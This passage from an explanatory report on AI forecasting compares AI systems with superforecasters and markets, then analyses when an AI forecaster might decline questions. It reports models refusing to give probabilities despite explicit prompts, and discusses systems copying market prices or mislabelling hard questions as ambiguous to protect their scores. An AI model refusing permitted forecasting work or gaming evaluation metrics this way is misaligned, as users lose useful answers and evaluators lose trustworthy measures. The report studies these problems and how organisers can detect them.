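Good Judgment's third objection was that nobody had checked whether the top systems were copying market prices. The Institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better on market questions than they would have by submitting the price they were shown. Cassi scored 5.7 Brier Index points more than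 it would have by doing that, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points more. So plain copying can't account for Cassi's score, though Dominus can't tell how any outside system arrived at its forecasts. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some of them mentioned it in their explanations.

Good Judgment cited two pieces of outside evidence. The first was a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did no better than the market on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, but this is one narrow subject, and Good Judgment chose which of its successes to describe. The second was that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every match. That was true of the results published by July, but in September Metaculus published the spring result of −1.25.

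Dominus's correction for the superforecasters' mix of market questions in 2024, described earlier, changed their margin by only 0.0006, which suggests that the mix gave them little advantage. Compared with the overall pool, they had more questions priced in the middle of the range and fewer priced near 0% or 100%, and the effects of these two differences almost cancelled out.

This is good evidence that the mix of market prices didn't distort the comparison. The confidence interval for the superforecasters' margin is more than 50 times as wide as the correction. But the estimate sorts questions only by price. It can't show how superforecasters would do on the subjects in the news in 2026, or whether two years of practice and better AI tools would have improved their forecasts. It also leaves out the dataset questions, which count for half of the overall score and on which the Institute says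 AI systems caught up with superforecasters in May.

Another objection, from a reader of Bastani and colleagues' report, is that ForecastBench puts AI at a disadvantage by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection is weaker for a system like Cassi, which combines several models. Metaculus's matches avoid the problem by putting ten bots against ten people.

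The Metaculus matches are better evidence for near-parity than ForecastBench, because the AI systems and people forecast the same questions at about the same time. The spring and summer results are consistent with the Institute's announcement. But the questions resolve within a few months, so the matches can't show whether AI systems do as well as people on longer-range forecasts.

Other tournaments are weaker evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, but compares results like these to exhibition matches. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was citing ForecastBench and the Cup as showing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance"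 on traditional questions. This claim is stronger than the Institute's own wording, and the Cup ranks participants by total scores, which depend heavily on how many questions they answer.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The round could settle much of the argument if the superforecasters and the leading AI systems answer the same questions on the same dates. Good Judgment worries that another one-off comparison would soon be out of date, since the next generation of models would again have no questions in common with the superforecasters. It would prefer a continuous competition in which both sides keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have asked.

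## When an AI forecaster should be allowed to decline

Developers can also build an AI forecaster to decline questions it could have answered, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining has a clear benefit for factual questions, because saying "I don't know" avoids misleading people with a wrong answer. The benefit is less clear in forecasting, because a forecaster can admit ignorance and still give a probability.

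### The case against declining

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a bill will pass can say 50% or, better, give the share of similar bills that pass, whereas someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso has to guess or stay silent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests AI models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, notes that always forecasting this base rate can score well when most questions end the same way. If 27% of events happen, always saying 27% gives an expected Brier score of 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Where a market exists, a system can repeat its price, which few AI systems have beaten.

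On this view, a system that declines to answer is just withholding something useful. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt that tells models to give a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to fall back on the base rate. Some models replied that they didn't know, possibly because of their safety training. In a trial on 200 questions, the best of four longer prompts still drew an average of 88 refusals.

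The weak point in the argument is that a number alone doesn't show what evidence it is based on. A researcher who has studied a close election for a month may say 50%, and so may someone who has never heard of the country. A reader who wants to combine several opinions should give the researcher's forecast a lot of weight and the other none. A short note such as "base rate only, no research" would distinguish them. So the argument is a good reason to answer instead of declining, but it doesn't justify giving a number without such a note.

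### Testing the reasons for declining

When research costs more than it is worth, an AI forecaster can skip it and still answer with the market price or the base rate, which cost almost nothing, so the cost of research alone doesn't justify declining. Running searches and polling several models costs money on every question, and the gain can be small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts the possible edge over a well-calibrated market price at about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. If research costs $2 a question and the user values each 0.01 of improvement at $1, the research is worth buying only when the expected improvement over the price is more than 0.02.

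Saving money this way also requires the system to know in advance where research would help. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. Untrained models overestimated their abilities, and prompting alone didn't fix that. Training by trial and error raised one small model's decision score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.53 to 0.80 on maths questions and from 0.46 to 0.67 on science questions. The researchers could check directly whether the model was able to solve each problem, which isn't possible with a forecast because a single outcome gives little evidence of whether the probability was good.

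Ambiguity is a better reason to hesitate. Suppose a question asks whether a government will "collapse" this year, and there is a 60% chance that the judges will count a cabinet resignation as a collapse. If the probability of a collapse is 90% when resignations count and 20% when they don't, the right forecast in a tournament is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. But that number doesn't help someone who wants to know about a resignation. The system should give both probabilities or ask which meaning the user intends.

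A third argument is that the user often already has a better source, usually a market price. But, as with the Covid-19 models, a worse forecast can still improve a better one. Suppose the market's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and a model's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. Leaving out the error that no forecaster can avoid because the outcomes are uncertain, the market's expected squared error is 0.01 and the model's is 0.04. A mix of 80% market and 20% model has an error of 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.008, a fifth less than the market's alone.

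Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula. If d is the model's forecast minus the market's, and e is the market's forecast minus the outcome, then

best weight on the model = −E[de] ÷ E[d²], and improvement in Brier score = E[de]² ÷ E[d²],

where E means the average over questions. The model helps if it tends to disagree with the market in the direction that corrects the market's mistakes, however inaccurate it is by itself.

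One study tested whether mixing in AI forecasts improves outside forecasts, which came mostly from markets and crowds. It used 4,974 questions and four openly available models that couldn't search the web. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, but mixing the models in still improved those forecasts by 3.35%. The models' combined weight in the mix was about 0.20 for the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

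A stronger system shows the same pattern. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecaster built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system scored 0.126, the market price scored 0.111, and a mix of the two that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106.

This also counts against repeating the market price whenever the system is unsure. In Tiwari and colleagues' data, models could add only about half as much to an outside forecast when they were shown it first. Copying the price protects the system's score, but a user who already has the price learns nothing. That user is better off with the system's independent estimate and a warning that the market is usually more accurate.

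The last reason is that some forecasts do harm even when accurate. A trusted system that announces a 10% chance that a particular bank will fail this month could start the run that brings the bank down. Answering 50% instead would be false and more alarming. Refusing makes sense here, but the system has to refuse all questions on the subject, whatever its estimates. If it published low estimates of bank failure and held back high ones, readers could infer from each refusal that the estimate was high, and the published estimates would be too optimistic on average, like the earnings forecasts of analysts who stay silent about bad news.

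### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Outside forecasting, researchers study declining to answer under the name selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) traces the idea to a rule for classifiers that Chow published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below d. With Brier scores, the default score replaces d, which gives the answer-or-skip condition from earlier.

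Choosing d is hard, so researchers usually report results at every level of caution. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with this approach. The risk-coverage curve plots a system's risk (its average loss on the questions it answers) against its coverage (the share of questions it answers) as its threshold for answering changes.

Suppose a third of the questions have a true probability of 95%, a third 80% and a third 60%, and the system knows this. The expected Brier scores in the three groups are 0.0475, 0.16 and 0.24. If the system drops the most uncertain questions first, the curve passes through these points:

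| Questions answered | Coverage | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.149 |
| 95% and 80% groups | 67% | 0.104 |
| 95% group only | 33% | 0.048 |

The area under the curve summarizes the whole range in one number, and lower is better. Here it is 0.086. A system with the same forecasts that skipped questions at random would have a flat curve and an area of 0.149. If the system's probabilities were all off by 10 points but it dropped questions in the same order, the area would be 0.096. A low area therefore requires both accurate forecasts and dropping the right questions.

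Some systems can't produce a whole curve, because their makers trained them to decline at one fixed rate. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one model answers 5% of a set of factual questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers only 0.05% of all the questions wrongly, against 8% for the second, but it answers only about 5% correctly, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at declining, because the second might also get 99% right if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. They therefore compare risk at matched coverage, raising the second model's threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

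The same problem affects forecasters. If a rival system answers a third of the questions and scores 0.06, it looks better than the system in the table, which scores 0.104 on two-thirds of them. But when the system in the table also answers only a third, it scores 0.048, which is better than the rival's score.

Judging a system on risk alone can also reward it for declining every question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a system that always declines has no measurable risk. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting*, deal with this by setting a minimum coverage and finding the rule that meets it with the lowest risk. They also let a system decline part of a question, which suits many real requests better than having to answer all of it or none. A system asked for the next 12 months of sales may forecast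 five and stop. Under their rule, it adds another month only while the extra expected error stays below a fixed amount.

If a risk-coverage curve uses raw Brier scores, its low-risk end holds the questions that are easy for everyone. An evaluator who wants to know where a forecaster is worth consulting should instead plot the forecaster's margin over the market or the crowd. Using the margin can reverse the order in which a system should drop questions.

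### Answering, searching or deferring to the market

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, measured where AI forecasters beat the market price. They took 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and asked ten AI models for forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The models couldn't see the price. The measure is

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score),

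so a positive number means that the model beat the market. With search, none of the ten had positive skill overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, at −0.07. But the results depended heavily on how uncertain the market was:

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Models that beat the market | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | 0 of 10 | −0.69 |
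| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | 0 of 10 | −0.19 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | 2 of 10 | +0.07 |
| 40–60% | 129 | 7 of 10 | +0.30 |

A system that dropped the most uncertain questions first would have given up the forecasts on which it added most. Results also varied with timing, since four models beat the market just after it opened, but all ten did much worse than the price just before it closed. The late gap looks larger than it is because the skill measure divides by the market's score. If the market scores 0.02 on nearly settled questions, a skill of −0.8 means that the model scored 0.036.

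Search improved every model's overall skill, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. The largest reversal was in politics, where search lowered the skill of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from −0.005, nearly matching the market, to −0.484.

Lee and colleagues suggest treating forecasting as a choice among three actions: answer directly, search and then answer, or defer to the market price. They haven't built or tested a system that chooses among them. By a rough calculation, if Claude Opus 4.5 had forecast only when the price was between 30% and 70%, and copied the price otherwise, its overall skill would have been about +0.10 instead of −0.07. It would have made its own forecast on 229 of 750 occasions. The calculation assumes that the market's prices were calibrated and spread evenly within each band.

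That estimate is too favourable, because the same results were used to choose the rule and to test it. The benchmark has only 150 markets, the same market appears up to five times, and the researchers give no margins of error. Newer models may also need to defer less. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of forecasts and reports three models, including Claude Fable 5, that scored better than the market price by 0.003 to 0.008 on average.

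A system that defers also needs a way to tell when to do so. Tiwari and colleagues compared two signals for predicting when a model would beat the outside forecast on a question. The model's stated confidence did no better than chance, while its past record against the outside forecasts picked the more promising of two questions about 68% of the time. A rule based on past results therefore looks safer than one based on the model's stated confidence.

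### An early test of choosing when to forecast

Halawi and colleagues had tried selective forecasting two years earlier, with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The system searched for news, summarised the articles and averaged six forecasts. On questions from five forecasting sites, it scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowds. They argued that people in tournaments don't answer every question on every date, so the system shouldn't have to either.

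"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" reports that, on the validation set, its system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question was fairly new, and when the search found plenty of articles. The researchers then applied these conditions to a test set of later questions. Because they fixed the conditions before seeing the test results, this is better evidence than a rule chosen in hindsight.

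| Condition on the test set | Share of forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three of five forecast dates | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| All three | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system's average Brier score worsened from 0.179 to 0.240 when it chose its questions, because it chose hard ones. It improved only relative to the crowd. Ranking systems by average Brier score would therefore have penalized it for choosing well.

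The system's advantage over the crowd was also much smaller on the test questions than on the validation questions. When the crowd was unsure, the advantage fell from 0.047 to 0.002. With all three conditions, the lead was 0.007, which Halawi and colleagues describe as more than 1.5 standard errors. The usual standard for ruling out luck is about two. Requiring five articles didn't help.

A rule for declining that is fixed in advance can fail completely when conditions change. In *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) used validation data to set thresholds for declining to forecast quantities such as electricity use, then applied those thresholds unchanged to test data. In some cases conditions had shifted so much that the system declined every test forecast. Evaluators should therefore report both the target coverage and the coverage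 achieved.

Even in this test, averaging the system's and the crowd's forecasts worked better than choosing between them. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, a plain average scored 0.237, better than either alone. On the full test set, an average that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone.

### What a trading agent's profits show

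An AI system that bets on prediction markets declines most questions because it trades only when its probability differs enough from the price. If traders can buy a "yes" contract at 52 cents and sell one at 48, a system that believes the probability is 51% has no profitable trade. Its trading record therefore doesn't show whether it skipped a question because it knew nothing about it or because it agreed with the market.

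Profit has a big advantage over an average score because choosing easy questions doesn't raise it. Suppose a contract on a near-certain event costs 97 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. If 97% is the right probability, the buyer expects to gain nothing. An agent makes money, on average, only when the price is wrong and it bets on the right side. Betting therefore removes the reward for difficulty selection but still rewards knowledge selection.

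But profit isn't a measure of accuracy either. Suppose the market says 50%, the true probability is 60%, and the agent says 90%. The agent's squared error in the probability is 0.09 and the market's is 0.01, so the agent is the worse forecaster. Yet it buys "yes" for 50 cents and gains 10 cents a contract on average. For a trader who buys more contracts the further the price is from their forecast, Gu and colleagues show that

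expected profit = accuracy edge over the market + distance from the market − cost of moving the price.

With Brier scores, the distance is the squared gap between the agent's probability and the price. In the example, the accuracy edge is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the distance is 0.4² = 0.16. Ignoring the cost of moving the price, the trader makes −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08, which is the profit on 0.8 of a contract at 10 cents per contract. An overconfident agent can make money as long as its probability is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

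Accurate forecasters can also lose money if they bet badly. For example, an agent might face eleven questions that the market prices at 50%. On one, the true probability is 90%, and the agent correctly forecasts that. On each of the other ten, the true probability is 45%, and the agent forecasts 55%. The agent's expected Brier score is better than the market's by about 0.008 per question. If it buys one "yes" contract on every question, then on average it gains 40 cents on the first and loses 5 cents on each of the others, for a total loss of 10 cents. Betting in proportion to its disagreement with the market would have made a profit on average.

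Gu and colleagues simulated trades on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. One version of GPT-5.5 had a slightly worse Brier score than the market but still returned 16.8% on the money it staked. Its accuracy lowered the return by 15.4 percentage points, while the distance between its forecasts and the market's raised it by about 32. The simulation assumed that the agent's own trades didn't move prices. The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, also had an agent trade real money for a month. They describe the results as encouraging, but a month is a short time for judging a trader.

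An agent's profits also depend on decisions other than its forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the same forecaster and varied only how the agent selected bets, sized them and limited risk, and the trading results changed materially. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Luck is a bigger problem, because many bets can depend on one event. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what traders would have earned on Kalshi during the 2024 US elections by trusting other forecasts. Trusting Polymarket's prices would have earned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contracts and 49 cents in the battleground states, but would have lost money on the governors' races. The same candidate won every battleground state, so those profits are closer to one correct forecast than to several. The one statistical model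 that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and had traded so little that a trader couldn't have bet much at those prices.

Steady profits after fees over many unrelated events are good evidence that an agent's forecasts contain information missing from market prices, but they provide little evidence of how it would do on the questions it skipped.

### How to report declined questions

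An organiser can force an answer to every question, give declined questions a stated default score, or publish the score on answered questions together with the coverage. To compare these rules, take the three equal groups of questions again. Suppose the system gives the true probabilities in the 95% and 80% groups, but would give 80% in the group where 60% is right. It detects this error and declines those questions. The market gives the right probabilities in all three groups.

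| Rule | Reported Brier score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 0.163 | Users receive forecasts that the system would rather not give |
| Default of 50% | 0.153 | Hides whether the system was right to decline |
| Default of the market price | 0.149 | Hides the same thing, and works only where a market exists |
| Score with coverage | 0.104 at 67% | Rewards skipping hard questions |

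If the system had known the answers to the hard questions and declined out of excessive caution, only the first row would change, from 0.163 to 0.149. The other rules give the same score whether declining was wise or too cautious.

An organiser can get that information without passing bad forecasts on to users. The system submits a probability for every question and marks the ones it would decline. The organiser keeps the forecasts for the marked questions sealed until they resolve, then compares the system's margin over the market on the two groups. In the example, the system ties with the market on the questions it answers and loses by 0.04 on those it declines, so it is good at judging which questions to decline. Many systems could do this without extra computation, since they already produce an answer and then withhold it if their confidence is too low.

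Leaving the decision outside the model may not reduce quality either. On factual questions, Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to decline with a confidence threshold applied to the original model. With the best measure of confidence, about 85% of the questions the threshold rejected were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84% of those the trained model declined. The threshold also lets an organiser choose what share of questions to answer, whereas the trained model's share barely changed even when the researchers changed its incentives.

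Default scores remain useful for checking how much the gaps could matter. Alur and colleagues worried that web searches had leaked the outcomes of some past questions to their system. When they replaced its forecast with 50% on every heavily suspect question, its Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so the suspect questions didn't drive the result.

Finally, a system can log its reason for declining each question, and the organiser can treat each case according to the reason. If the wording is ambiguous, the organiser can fix it or drop the question for everyone. If the system judged that research wasn't worth the effort, it should receive the score of the fallback it named. If it deferred to another source, it should receive that source's score. Refusals of harmful questions should be counted separately, since asking for a sealed forecast would defeat the purpose of refusing.

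A developer could easily misuse reasons for declining by labelling every difficult question ambiguous. The organiser can check by asking a few people to read a random sample of the questions given each label, without knowing which system declined them. If a system calls 50 questions ambiguous and the readers agree with that label for only a fifth of the sample, the organiser can restore the questions and give the system a default score on them.
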